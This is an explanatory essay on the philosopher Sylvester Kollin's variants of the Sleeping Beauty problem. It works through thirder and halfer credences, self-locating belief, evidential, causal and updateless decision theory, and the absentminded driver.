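# Sylvester Kollin on Sleeping Beauty, imperfect recall and decision theory

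## Who Kollin is, and the problem he starts from

Sylvester Kollin is a PhD student in practical philosophy at Stockholm University. On his personal page, he lists his interests as decision theory, formal epistemology and normative ethics. His dissertation is about decisions under severe uncertainty, where the decision-maker has no precise probabilities, and under unawareness, where some of the possibilities have never occurred to the decision-maker. He also writes as SMK on LessWrong, a web forum whose users have long been interested in decision theory.

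He has written only a little there about memory loss and self-location, mainly *Some Variants of Sleeping Beauty*, a post of 1 March 2023 co-written with EOC. It contains seventeen short puzzles based on the Sleeping Beauty thought experiment. Some replace the coin with a mathematical fact, and others add a predictor or a time loop. They give solutions to three puzzles and a hint for a fourth, and introduce the set as "not to be taken all too seriously". When a reader asked whether the puzzles had changed his own view of the rules at stake, Kollin answered, "No, not really! This was mostly just for fun."

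That answer comes from his forum comments, which LessWrong collects as *All of SMK's Comments + Replies*. They include a short remark under the post about two ways of declining to update, and longer exchanges about functional decision theory, self-fulfilling beliefs, and whether academic philosophers had some of LessWrong's ideas first. His user page also shows *Open-minded updatelessness*, a co-written post about agents who commit to a plan and later discover a possibility they had not thought of.

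### Sleeping Beauty

The philosopher Adam Elga gave the Sleeping Beauty thought experiment its standard form in 2000. Researchers put you to sleep for two days. During that time they wake you briefly, once if a fair coin lands Heads and twice if it lands Tails. After each waking, they give you a drug that makes you forget it. When you first wake, how strongly should you believe that the coin landed Heads?

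Most later versions of the problem specify the days. In the version on LessWrong's reference page, *Sleeping Beauty Paradox*, the researchers wake Beauty on Monday whether the coin lands Heads or Tails, and on Tuesday only if it lands Tails. She knows these rules but can't tell which day it is when she wakes. In *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, Winkler estimates that about 100 articles have been written on the problem.

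The puzzle is hard because Beauty is uncertain both about the world (how the coin landed) and about where she is in it (whether today is Monday). Philosophers call beliefs of the second kind self-locating, or *de se*. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, asks how self-locating evidence should change beliefs about the world in general.

People who answer 1/3 are called thirders, and their simplest argument is a count of wakings. In a thousand runs of the experiment, about 500 come up Heads and produce 500 wakings, while the other 500 come up Tails and produce 1,000. A third of the 1,500 wakings therefore happen after Heads. Beauty can't tell which of these wakings she is in, so she should give Heads a probability of 1/3.

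Halfers answer 1/2. On Sunday, before the researchers put her to sleep, Beauty gave Heads a probability of 1/2 because the coin is fair. She was also certain that she would wake at least once and that waking would feel exactly as it does now. She has therefore learned nothing she did not expect to learn whichever way the coin fell, so halfers say she has no reason to change that probability. A halfer can accept the thirder's count of wakings and still deny that Beauty should treat her present waking as a random draw from them.

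Elga argues for 1/3 without appealing to the long run. Suppose the researchers toss the coin only after the Monday waking, which makes no difference to the rules. (Bostrom (2007) words the question this way, asking for Beauty's credence on Monday that the coin "will fall heads".) If Beauty then learns that today is Monday, she knows the fair coin has not yet been tossed, and 1/2 seems the only sensible credence in Heads. So "Heads and Monday" must be as likely as "Tails and Monday". If the coin landed Tails, she cannot tell Monday from Tuesday, so "Tails and Monday" is also as likely as "Tails and Tuesday". These three cases are equally likely and are the only possibilities, so each gets 1/3.

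On waking, a halfer assigns credence 1/2 to "Heads and Monday" and 1/4 to each of the Tails days. If she then learns that it is Monday, she rules out Tuesday and rescales, and her credence in Heads rises to 2/3, even though nobody has tossed the coin yet. David Lewis, the best-known halfer, accepted this result. Many others regard it as the worst feature of the position.

The dispute continues. In *Sleeping Beauty*, Ackermans (2024) challenges the halfer's main supporting claim, that Beauty learns nothing when she wakes. In his analogy, she has a lucid dream on each of the two days, however the coin lands. While dreaming, she distinguishes four cases (Heads or Tails, Monday or Tuesday) and gives each a credence of 1/4. When someone wakes her, she rules out Tuesday after Heads, since she would not be woken then, and gives the other three cases 1/3 each. A halfer might answer that Beauty has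 no dream in the original story, so she never held the four-way credence that waking is supposed to change. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) argues that principles Lewis's followers accept already imply that the dreamer's credence in Heads should be below 1/2 once she wakes. He needs two further assumptions to show that it should be exactly 1/3.

### Two rules for counting oneself

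Each answer follows from a more general rule. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one multiplies the prior probability of each possible world by the number of observers or awakenings in it that match one's own situation. The Heads world has a prior of 1/2 and one awakening, so its weight is 1/2. The Tails world has the same prior but two awakenings, so its weight is 1. Dividing by the total weight of 3/2 gives Heads a probability of 1/3.

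Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one leaves the probabilities of the worlds unchanged and treats oneself as a random member of some reference class within each world. Beauty therefore gives heads and tails probability 1/2 each, even though tails has more awakenings. She assigns all of the heads probability to Monday and splits the tails probability between Monday and Tuesday.

The gap between the two rules grows with the number of wakings. If Beauty wakes a thousand times after Tails, SIA has her give Heads a probability of 1/1,001, though her only evidence is that she has woken. SSA keeps her at 1/2 however many wakings the researchers add, provided the reference class contains only her own awakenings. If the class also includes the waking moments of everyone else on Earth, then with two wakings after Tails, finding oneself to be Beauty is about twice as likely in the Tails world,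 and SSA gives an answer close to 1/3. SSA's weakness is that it doesn't specify which class to use. Halfers have a related difficulty. Conitzer points out that they disagree about how their answer extends to other examples and do not always give a full generalisation.

### What forgetting does to ordinary updating

For most purposes, the standard way to revise one's beliefs is conditioning. When an agent learns *E*, she sets her new probability for *A* to her old probability for *A* given *E*, which is P(*A* and *E*) divided by P(*E*). The rule works well for an agent who only gains information. Under this rule, anything with probability 1 stays at 1, whatever she learns later.

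Conditioning doesn't account for forgetting. Someone who sees rain at breakfast is certain of it then. If she has forgotten it by evening, she should be less than certain, but conditioning on new evidence can't make her so, because it only adds to the facts she is already certain of.

On Sunday Beauty was certain that it was Sunday, and when she wakes she is certain that it is not. Conditioning cannot produce this change, because it cannot take a probability from 1 to 0. If it is Monday, she has not forgotten anything yet, but she cannot rule out that it is Tuesday and that she has forgotten a whole waking. She could condition on what she can state without mentioning "now", namely that she wakes at some time during the experiment. But that had probability 1 on Sunday, so conditioning on it leaves Heads at 1/2. To condition on "I am awake now" instead, she needs an earlier probability for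 that sentence, spread over the days, which her Sunday self did not have. SIA and SSA are competing proposals for supplying it.

Decision theorists say a decision problem involves imperfect recall when the agent forgets something it once knew or did. Absentmindedness is a kind of imperfect recall in which the agent can't tell whether it has already faced the present choice, like a driver who doesn't know whether he has already passed his exit. Beauty becomes absentminded once the researchers offer her a choice each time she wakes, and she then has to work out what to choose as well as what to believe.

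### Three ways to choose

The two best-known theories of choice recommend different actions in Newcomb's problem. A predictor who has been right 99 times in 100 has set out two boxes and left, so their contents can no longer change. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if the predictor predicted that you would take both.

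Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that would be the best news, counting everything it is evidence for. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is strong evidence that the million is not there, so the expected value is $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $11,000, and you take one box. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act with the best expected effects and hold fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Your choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever it contains, so you take both.

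People often object to EDT with a medical case in which an inherited condition causes both smoking and early death. Smoking is then bad news, so EDT seems to require giving it up, even though quitting would not prolong anyone's life. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Kollin disputes this reading, citing the philosophers Ellery Eells and Arif Ahmed. He argues that a desire to smoke plausibly comes before the smoking, and that once you have noticed the desire, smoking is no further evidence that you have the condition. Whether an act is good or bad news depends on what the agent already knows, which is also why EDT and CDT agree in the next problem.

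In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands Tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands Heads, you receive $10,000, but only if the predictor foresaw that you would have paid on Tails. You know the coin has landed Tails, and the predictor is asking for the money. You refuse under both CDT and EDT, because paying won't cause a reward and, since you already know the coin didn't land Heads, isn't evidence of one either.

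Updateless decision theory (UDT) gives the opposite result. Under UDT, an agent follows the policy that looks best from its prior, even after learning which situation it is in. Before the toss, paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. So the agent pays, even though it knows it can't win anything this time. Wei Dai, who first stated the theory explicitly on LessWrong, describes his original version as evidential, so it is roughly EDT applied to whole policies and evaluated from the prior.

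The case for paying is that payers do better on average. According to Schwarz, a philosopher who has reviewed the closely related functional decision theory of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, they hold that one should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. Someone who refuses can reply that, whatever the average, the person being asked for $100 is in the Tails case and can only lose by paying.

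Kollin, writing as SMK, thinks it is not quite right to call an agent inconsistent for refusing to pay. The common complaint is that before the toss she would like to bind herself to pay, and afterwards she does not want to. But under what philosophers call sophisticated choice, she foresees that she will refuse and plans around it, so she never departs from a plan she has made.

### Whether the credence can be settled on its own

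Betting doesn't clearly settle the argument between halfers and thirders, because the break-even price depends on how many bets count. Suppose Beauty can buy, at every waking, a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed Heads, at a price of *x* dollars. After Heads she buys one ticket and gains 1 − *x*. After Tails she buys two and loses 2*x*. Judged from Sunday, her expected gain is ½(1 − *x*) − ½(2*x*), which is zero when *x* is 1/3, the thirder's probability for Heads. But if the researchers honour only one ticket per experiment, the break-even price is 1/2, the halfer's probability. LessWrong gives both calculations and reports that people dispute what either proves.

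Even if Beauty is offered a ticket at every waking, her credence cannot be inferred from the price she will pay. Her two wakings after Tails are much like the players in LessWrong's *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, who reason identically in separate rooms and cannot affect each other. A thirder who follows CDT treats the other waking's purchase as fixed and considers only the current ticket. She values it at ⅓(1 − *x*) − ⅔*x*, so she will pay up to 1/3. A halfer who follows EDT takes her purchase as evidence that she also buys at the other waking. She therefore counts the Tails loss twice, which gives ½(1 − *x*) − ½(2*x*), and she too will pay up to 1/3.

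So two people who disagree about the coin behave the same way, and both follow the plan that looked best on Sunday. If they swap decision theories, both depart from that plan. The halfer with CDT pays up to 50 cents, which is too much. The thirder with EDT stops at 20 cents, which is too little, because she counts the second waking twice, once in her credence and once in her choice. This pattern is well known in the literature on the problem, but Kollin and EOC do not go through it in their post.

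Does the right credence depend on the right decision theory? Stuart Armstrong, in a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, avoids the question by working out what Beauty should do without first assigning her a probability. His answer depends on how she values the other copies of herself. Russell (2020), in *Sleeping Beauty's Evidence*, holds that Beauty should have the credence her evidence supports, regardless of bets. Kollin leaves the question open. When a commenter asked what the "should" in his puzzles was meant to achieve, he replied that it stands for whatever one thinks epistemic rationality requires, which might be accuracy or something else. In two of his variants, however, a predictor weights the coin according to the credence Beauty is going to report, so her belief becomes something like a choice.

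## Kollin's variants of Sleeping Beauty

In sixteen of the seventeen puzzles in *Some Variants of Sleeping Beauty*, the question is what you should believe when you wake. In the other, Sleeping Counterfact, it is whether you should hand over money. Kollin and EOC keep the drug and the forgetting, but change something else that the usual arguments for 1/2 and 1/3 rely on. In Sleeping Newcomb, the coin's chance of landing Heads depends on what you believe about it. Sleeping Logic and Sleeping Riemann replace the coin with a mathematical fact, which could not have been otherwise. Sleeping Nested puts the whole experiment inside one of its own branches. In most of the others, it is hard to say what to count, because the sleeper may be a zombie or a copy, or may wake infinitely often. The paper's tone is light.

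### Sleeping Newcomb

Omega, a superintelligence that often plays the predictor in LessWrong's thought experiments, runs both versions of Sleeping Newcomb. It predicts what credence in Heads you will report when you wake, and weights the coin based on that prediction. If it predicts *p*, the coin in Sleeping Newcomb-1 has a chance *p* of landing Heads. In Sleeping Newcomb-2 the chance is 1 − *p*, so if Omega predicts a high credence in Heads, the coin will probably land Tails. As usual, you wake once after Heads and twice after Tails.

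Kollin and EOC first treat your credence as evidence of what Omega predicted, and look for a fixed point, which is a credence that remains correct by your own lights once you account for what it implies about the coin. In version 1, a thirder gives Heads a weight of *p* and Tails a weight of 2(1 − *p*), because Tails brings two wakings. Her credence in Heads should then be *p* / (*p* + 2(1 − *p*)), which simplifies to *p*/(2 − *p*). Setting this equal to *p* gives *p*² = *p*, so the only fixed points are 0 and 1. A halfer adopts the coin's chance as her credence, so every *p* is a fixed point for her. They add in a footnote that, since every credence works, she should "arguably go with zero or one".

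In version 2 the thirder's weights are 1 − *p* for Heads and 2*p* for Tails, so her credence in Heads should be (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*). Setting that equal to *p* gives *p*² + 2*p* − 1 = 0. The only positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.414, which Kollin and EOC round to 0.42. This number is irrational, and another footnote raises the question of whether rationality can require irrational credences. The halfer needs 1 − *p* = *p*, so she answers 1/2.

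A fixed point can exist even if no one can reason their way to it. Kollin, as SMK, raised this in a comment on fixed-point decision theory, a LessWrong proposal under which an agent may hold only fixed-point beliefs and picks whichever of them has the best results. His own puzzles contain examples, though he does not work them out. Suppose a thirder in version 1 starts at 1/2. She infers that the coin is fair, which moves her to 1/3. A credence of 1/3 implies that the coin lands Heads a third of the time, which moves her to 1/5, then 1/9, and so on towards the fixed point at 0. She can be at the other fixed point, 1, only if she starts there. In version 2 she moves from 1/2 to 1/3 and back to 1/2, and repeats this cycle without ever reaching the fixed point at 0.414.

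Fixed-point decision theory also gives the halfer in version 1 an odd freedom to choose her beliefs. If she has bet $100 on Heads, she can choose to be certain of Heads, and she will be right.

Kollin and EOC give different answers for an epistemic version of CDT, in which you hold fixed whatever your credence can't cause. Omega has already weighted the coin when you wake, so you can only estimate the weighting. On a uniform prior, the average chance of Heads is 1/2, so the halfer answers 1/2 and the thirder, who counts Tails twice, answers 1/3. The answers are the same in version 2, because if *p* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so is 1 − *p*.

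The thirder can't keep her answer of 1/3 if she then considers what it tells her about the coin. In version 1, reporting 1/3 is excellent evidence that the coin's chance of Heads is 1/3, and her rule gives 1/5 for such a coin. In version 2, the same report suggests a chance of 2/3, for which her rule gives 1/2. The halfer can keep her answer of 1/2 in both versions.

### Choosing what to believe

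Epistemic decision theory treats adopting a credence as something like an act, with accuracy as the goal. Kollin refers to the version that philosopher Hilary Greaves published in 2013 and quotes several of her examples, including Leap and Imps. In Leap, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, and his chance of jumping across equals his credence that he will succeed, so any credence he adopts will be correct. Sleeping Newcomb-1 is much the same problem for a halfer, with a coin in place of the jump.

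In Imps, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. More children are waiting in a summerhouse. They can read her mind, and each comes out with a chance of 1 − *q*/2, where *q* is her credence that there is a child in front of her. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the others comes out with a chance of 1/2, so she can only guess whether they will. If she is certain that no child is there, they all come out, and she can predict that each of them will.

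The usual measure of inaccuracy here is the Brier score, the squared difference between a credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). With ten children in the summerhouse, Emily's expected penalty for believing what she sees is ten times 1/4, or 2.5, while her penalty for denying it is only 1. She therefore does better by this measure with an obviously false belief, and Kollin offers the case as a reason to think that epistemic rationality may require something besides accuracy. Someone who thinks accuracy is the only requirement can reply that a credence should be judged by how well it fits the world, not by whether it makes the world easier to fit.

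Kollin brought up Imps in his reply to the commenter who asked about "should". The commenter also asked whether giving the same answer at two wakings counts twice. Kollin replied that whether to maximise "individual, average or total accuracy is up to you". He meant the puzzles to be neutral on this question and to start arguments about it.

The choice matters even with an ordinary fair coin. In *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, Kierland and Monton (2003) calculated Beauty's expected Brier penalty in two ways. If she adds up the penalties from all her wakings, a credence of 1/3 in Heads gives a penalty of 1/3 and a credence of 1/2 gives 3/8. If she averages over the wakings in each world, 1/3 gives 5/18 and 1/2 gives 1/4. The thirder's answer minimizes the total, while the halfer's minimizes the average. One argument for using the total is that Beauty should care about every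 opinion she will hold. An argument for the average is that she should care only about her current opinion, and that the average is her best estimate of how inaccurate it is. Kierland and Monton find neither argument conclusive and think both goals are permissible.

Kollin regards the published version of Kierland and Monton's paper (2005) as a benchmark. In a comment on *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach*, a post that also sums Beauty's inaccuracy over repeated runs of the experiment, he asked for a clear statement of how its results relate to theirs. The split between 1/3 and 1/2 doesn't depend on using the Brier score. *To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings* gets the same two answers by minimising surprise, measured in bits. Beauty should say 1/3 if both of her surprises after Tails count, and 1/2 if only one does.

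Schwarz (2025) is less neutral in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*. He asks which way of changing her beliefs Beauty should favour on Sunday if she judges each by how accurate she expects the resulting beliefs to be. If only Monday's accuracy counted, she should wake with a credence of 1/2 in Heads and be certain that it is Monday. That would leave her badly wrong on Tuesday, so he holds that when a belief is bound to recur, every occurrence should count equally. He still concludes that 1/2 is the best credence for her to adopt on waking, although he accepts that her evidence then supports 1/3.

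Kollin and EOC do not score the answers to Sleeping Newcomb, so the calculation that follows is not theirs. In version 2, reporting *p* goes with a chance 1 − *p* of Heads and one penalty of (1 − *p*)², and with a chance *p* of Tails and two penalties of *p*². The expected total is therefore

(1 − *p*)³ + 2*p*³.

It is lowest where its slope, 6*p*² − 3(1 − *p*)², is zero. There, 1 − *p* equals √2 times *p*, so *p* is √2 − 1, the thirder's fixed point. Averaging instead gives (1 − *p*)³ + *p*³, which is lowest when *p* is 1/2, the halfer's value.

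Accuracy favours √2 − 1 here because the penalties balance, although Imps might suggest otherwise, since the report is tied to the coin's weighting. At that credence the total penalty is about 0.343 whichever way the coin lands, so a slightly different weighting would gain nothing. Under another rule, the most accurate credence can differ from the fixed point. If Omega made the chance of Heads 1 − *p*/2, the halfer's fixed point would be 2/3, but her average penalty would be lowest at 5/8, because the slightly lower credence makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

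In version 1, the same method breaks the halfer's tie. The expected average penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest when *p* is 1/2. That may be why Kollin and EOC suggested zero or one, though they don't give a reason.

### Sleeping Nested

In Sleeping Nested, the researchers toss a fair coin and wake you twice if it lands Tails. If it lands Heads, they wake you once and then immediately put you through Sleeping Nested, with a new toss and possibly another experiment inside that one.

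The number of wakings could be very large, but the expected number, *E*, is small. Half the time the coin lands Tails and you wake twice. The other half it lands Heads, and you wake once and then face the same problem again. So *E* = ½ · 2 + ½(1 + *E*), which gives *E* = 3. The expected number of wakings after Heads is therefore 1 + 3 = 4, compared with 2 after Tails. Kollin and EOC conclude that the puzzle is standard Sleeping Beauty in reverse, because Heads now brings twice as many expected wakings as Tails. A thirder should therefore give Heads a probability of 2/3, while a halfer stays at 1/2.

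Their question is about "the coin toss", but there may have been several, and the answer of 2/3 is for the first. Kollin and EOC don't ask about the latest toss before the present waking, for which the thirder's answer falls to 1/3. On average, the experiment contains one Heads toss, followed by one waking, and it always ends with a Tails toss, followed by two wakings, so only one waking in three comes directly after Heads.

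The halfer's answer changes too. If *k* Heads come before the first Tails, which has probability 1/2^(*k*+1), she wakes *k* + 2 times, and *k* of those wakings come directly after Heads. If she treats herself as a random one of her wakings in each world, she must average *k*/(*k* + 2) over all the possible values of *k*. Her credence that the latest toss landed Heads is therefore 3 − 4 ln 2, or about 0.23, while her credence that the first toss landed Heads is 1/2.

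*To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings* recounts a similar oddity that the philosopher Michael Titelbaum found in the standard problem. Suppose someone also tosses a coin on Tuesday, and nothing depends on the result. A halfer who splits her Tails credence evenly between the days has credence 1/2 that Monday's toss lands Heads, but 5/8 that *today's* toss does. The extra 1/8 is her credence that it is Tuesday and the second coin lands Heads. Both cases suggest that "my credence in Heads is 1/2" is an incomplete statement of the halfer's view until she says which toss she means.

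### Waking up to mathematics

In Sleeping Logic-1, the researchers wake you once if the 1,000th digit of π is even and twice if it is odd. If you have no idea what the digit is, you might begin with a credence of 1/2 in each possibility. A thirder then weights each credence by the number of wakings, as she would for a coin, and gets a credence of 1/3 that the digit is even.

That answer is harder to defend by counting wakings over many runs. A thousand runs of the coin experiment contain both Heads and Tails, but a thousand runs of Sleeping Logic-1 all use the same digit, so either every waking happens in an Even world or none does. To recover the ratio of one in three, the thirder has to imagine a series of experiments that use different digits and explain why that is the right series. She can also apply her more general rule and treat "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" as two possible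 worlds, although one of them is impossible.

Sleeping Logic-2 uses the third digit of π, which anyone who remembers 3.14 already knows. Multiplying a probability of zero by the number of wakings still gives zero, so thirders and halfers agree. Schwarz notes that the ideally rational agents of textbooks are certain of all logical truths. Such an agent would see no difference between the two Logic puzzles, so the disagreement in Sleeping Logic-1 can arise only for someone who hasn't done the calculation.

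In Sleeping Riemann, the researchers, some of them mathematicians from a very advanced civilisation, wake you once if the Riemann hypothesis is true and twice if it is false. The hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, was still open when Kollin and EOC wrote in 2023. If a thirder was 90 per cent confident of it beforehand, her confidence on waking would fall to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent. With a thousand wakings planned in the false case, it would fall below 1 per cent. Most mathematicians would find it strange to doubt a conjecture because of a sleep schedule, and a halfer can use this as an objection to the thirder. The thirder can answer that the schedule matters just as much to someone who has to bet on the hypothesis at every waking.

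On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sleeping Riemann is now a puzzle about a known truth, like the one about the third digit of π. Beauty wakes once, and if she knows about the proof when she goes to sleep, the number of planned wakings should not change her credence in the hypothesis. To restore the puzzle, the researchers would need a problem that is still open.

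Sleeping Past combines uncertainty about a digit of π with uncertainty about what counts as waking. You wake once in any case, but if the 1,000th digit is odd, a superintelligence gave you a perfectly realistic dream of this waking last week. The question is about your credence that a coin landed Heads, although the puzzle contains no coin. Presumably Kollin and EOC mean your credence that the digit is even.

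### Which awakenings count

A philosophical zombie behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experiences. In Sleeping p-zombie, a drug turns you into one for the second waking after Tails. If you can tell that you are conscious, you can rule that waking out. That leaves the first waking after Heads and the first after Tails, and a thirder gives them 1/2 each. But the zombie would also say that it is conscious and report the same credence, for what look like the same reasons. The puzzle is whether a waking counts because someone experiences it or because someone forms a belief during it. One commenter asked whether the zombie's answer counts toward the total score. If it does, the total penalty is the same as in the standard problem, and 1/3 is again the best answer.

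Sleeping Mary was meant to isolate experience in another way. It borrows from a well-known thought experiment about a scientist, Mary, who knows every scientific fact about colour but has never seen any. In this version, Beauty has all that knowledge, and if the coin lands Tails, a drug makes her colour-blind just before the second waking. A commenter on the post objected that she would notice. If she sees no colour, she knows that the coin landed Tails, and if she does see colour, both SIA and SSA give Heads 1/2. The authors conceded the point. They had tried and failed to find a set-up in which she learns only what an experience is like, without also learning an ordinary fact such as "I am colour-blind". They offered to add one to the post if the commenter could think of it.

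For SSA, the commenter's second claim holds if the reference class includes only wakings in colour, but not if it includes all of Beauty's wakings. In that case, she starts with credence 1/2 in Heads and 1/4 in each waking after Tails. Seeing colour rules out one of the Tails wakings, so her credence in Heads rises to 2/3, as it does for Lewis when Beauty learns that it is Monday.

Sleeping Parfit takes its name from Derek Parfit, who used teleporters to raise questions about personal identity. On Sunday you step into a machine that builds a perfect copy of you in another lab. If a coin lands Tails, the machine destroys the original, as it normally does, and the copy wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday. If it lands Heads, the machine leaves the original alive, and the original and the copy each wake once, on Monday. There are two wakings either way, so a thirder who counts them all should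 give Heads a credence of 1/2. If she counts only the wakings of her current body, there is one after Heads and two after Tails, so she should give it 1/3.

Kierland and Monton discuss a related case, Duplicating Beauty, in which God creates a duplicate of Beauty on a duplicate Earth if a coin lands Tails. They answer 1/2, arguing that Beauty need not care about the accuracy of other people's beliefs. They also argue against counting duplicates by considering a theory on which the world splits into a billion copies every second. Anyone who counts duplicates and starts with any credence above zero in the theory will become nearly certain of it within moments, without observing anything. If Beauty adds up her inaccuracies but leaves out those of duplicates, her answer to Duplicating Beauty rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while her answer to Sleeping Parfit falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

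In Sleeping Cardinalities, you sleep for eternity. After Heads, the researchers wake you a countable infinity of times, as many as there are whole numbers. After Tails, they wake you uncountably many times, too many to number even in an infinite list. A thirder needs the ratio between the two numbers of wakings, but ordinary arithmetic doesn't define it. If the smaller infinity is negligible next to the larger, she should be certain of Tails. A halfer can still assign 1/2 to Heads, but she can't divide that credence equally among the Heads wakings, because equal positive shares would add up to infinity and shares of zero would add up to zero.

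Thirders can face this kind of problem even when every possible number of wakings is finite. *To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings* takes an example from the philosopher Jacob Ross, in which Beauty wakes 2^*n* times with probability 1/2^*n*, for every positive whole number *n*. Thirders weight each *n* by its probability times its number of wakings, which is always 1, so every *n* should be equally probable. But infinitely many equal probabilities cannot sum to 1. The paper replies that no mortal agent could face the problem, because the expected number of wakings is infinite, and that an agent with an infinite expected lifespan would already be in difficulty with any theory of rational choice.

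Kollin and EOC do not mention a simpler problem with Sleeping Cardinalities. Each waking takes up some stretch of time, and no two wakings overlap. On an ordinary timeline, every such stretch contains an instant that is a rational number of seconds from the start. There are only countably many rational numbers, so there can be only countably many wakings, and the Tails branch, which requires uncountably many, can't happen. Unless time in the story is very unlike ours, Beauty should be certain of Heads.

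The post gives a hint only for Sleeping Rosswood, and it suggests a similar answer. After Heads, Beauty wakes once. After Tails, she wakes on days 1 to 10, and then a copy of her travels back and prevents the waking on day 1. She wakes on days 11 to 20, another copy goes back and prevents the waking on day 2, and so on without end. The hint is to choose any day *n* and ask whether Beauty wakes on it. She doesn't, because the *n*th copy prevents it. So although each round adds ten wakings and removes only one, none remain after Tails, and if Beauty finds herself awake, the coin landed Heads.

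## Two kinds of updating, and the choices they lead to

*Some Variants of Sleeping Beauty* describes a problem called Sleeping Counterfact, in which a perfect predictor leads the researchers. They wake Beauty on the usual schedule and ask her for $100 each time she wakes after Tails. If the coin lands Heads, they give her $250 when she wakes, but only if the predictor foresaw that she would pay both times after Tails. Should Beauty pay when she wakes and the researchers ask her for the money?

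Kollin commented under the post that Beauty can make or decline two updates. The first is the thirder's update on being awake, which lowers her credence in Heads from 1/2 to 1/3. The second is the update on being asked for money, from which she learns that the coin landed Tails, as in counterfactual mugging. He called an agent who declines the first update "anthropically updateless".

His calculations are evidential. If Beauty pays at one Tails waking, she can expect to pay at the other, so Tails costs her $200. Suppose she updates on being awake but not on the request. Paying is then worth

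⅓ × $250 − ⅔ × $200 = −$50,

so she refuses. If she makes neither update, paying is worth

½ × $250 − ½ × $200 = $25,

and she pays. Kollin gave no figure for an agent who takes the request into account, but it is easy to supply. She is certain of Tails, so paying is worth −$200, whatever she made of being awake.

The first two agents disagree because the prize is between $200 and $400. Beauty pays for any prize above $200 if she makes neither update, but only for a prize above $400 if she makes the thirder's update. As with the Heads tickets that Beauty could buy at every waking, a thirder who follows EDT counts the second waking twice, so she treats Tails as if it cost four payments instead of two. If she kept the thirder's credence but counted only the $100 in front of her, paying would be worth about $17, and her choice would match the plan that looked best on Sunday.

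A follower of CDT refuses to pay whatever her credence, as she does in counterfactual mugging. Paying now can't cause her to receive the $250 or to pay at the other waking, so it would only cost her $100. Before the prediction, she would have gladly committed to paying.

### The absentminded driver

This kind of double counting can happen without a predictor. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second takes him home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. Kollin doesn't seem to have written about this case, but it is the standard test for theories of absentminded choice.

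Since the driver can't tell the exits apart, he has to follow the same instruction at both. Always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, he reaches the motel with probability *p*² and home with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the trip is worth

*p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3*p*².

Tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 1.25 on average. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which is worth 4/3. Randomizing helps the driver only because he is absentminded. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in problems without absentmindedness, some definite plan is always at least as good as any random one.

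Once he reaches an exit, the plan no longer looks best to him. On every trip he comes to the first exit, and on two trips in three he also comes to the second, so his credence that this is the first should be 3/5. Suppose he holds that credence fixed and asks which *p* to use from now on. At the first exit, *p* is worth 4*p* − 3*p*², as before. At the second, it is worth 4 − 3*p*. His expected payoff is therefore

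⅗(4*p* − 3*p*²) + ⅖(4 − 3*p*),

which is highest when *p* is 1/3. By switching from 2/3 to 1/3 he expects to gain 0.2, although he has learned nothing unexpected and wants the same things as before. But if he uses 1/3 at both exits, the trip is worth only 1 as judged from the bar, no more than driving straight to the motel.

Adopting the new plan also makes the belief it was based on wrong. A driver who continues only a third of the time should be 3/4 sure that he is at the first exit, so he now prefers *p* = 1/2. If he keeps revising, he approaches *p* = 4/9, a fixed point where the plan is optimal given the credence it implies. That plan's expected payoff is about 1.19.

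Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They hold that the driver can decide only what to do at his current exit, and must take his behaviour at the other as given. Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he exits now, he gets 4 if this is the second exit, so his expected payoff is ⅖ × 4 = 1.6. If he continues now, he gets 1 if this is the second exit and an average of 2 if it is the first, so his expected payoff is ⅖ × 1 + ⅗ × 2 = 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

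In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) accept this assumption as plausible but not as the only reasonable one. They ask why the driver should think that changing his action now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances.

### Matching beliefs to decision theories

An evidentialist would ask the same question. The driver who varies only his present choice follows CDT, and his credence of 3/5 is a thirder's, since it comes from counting exits over many trips. Under EDT, he would treat his choice of *p* as evidence about both exits. He would also let his credence change with *p*, because the less often he continues, the more likely it is that he is still at the first exit. For a thirder that credence is 1/(1 + *p*), and the expected payoff becomes

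(8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*).

This is twice the plan's value from the bar, divided by 1 + *p*, the average number of exits he reaches per trip. Dividing by 1 + *p* favours plans on which he reaches fewer exits, so he leaves the highway too readily. He continues with probability of about 0.53, and his plan is worth about 1.28 from the bar.

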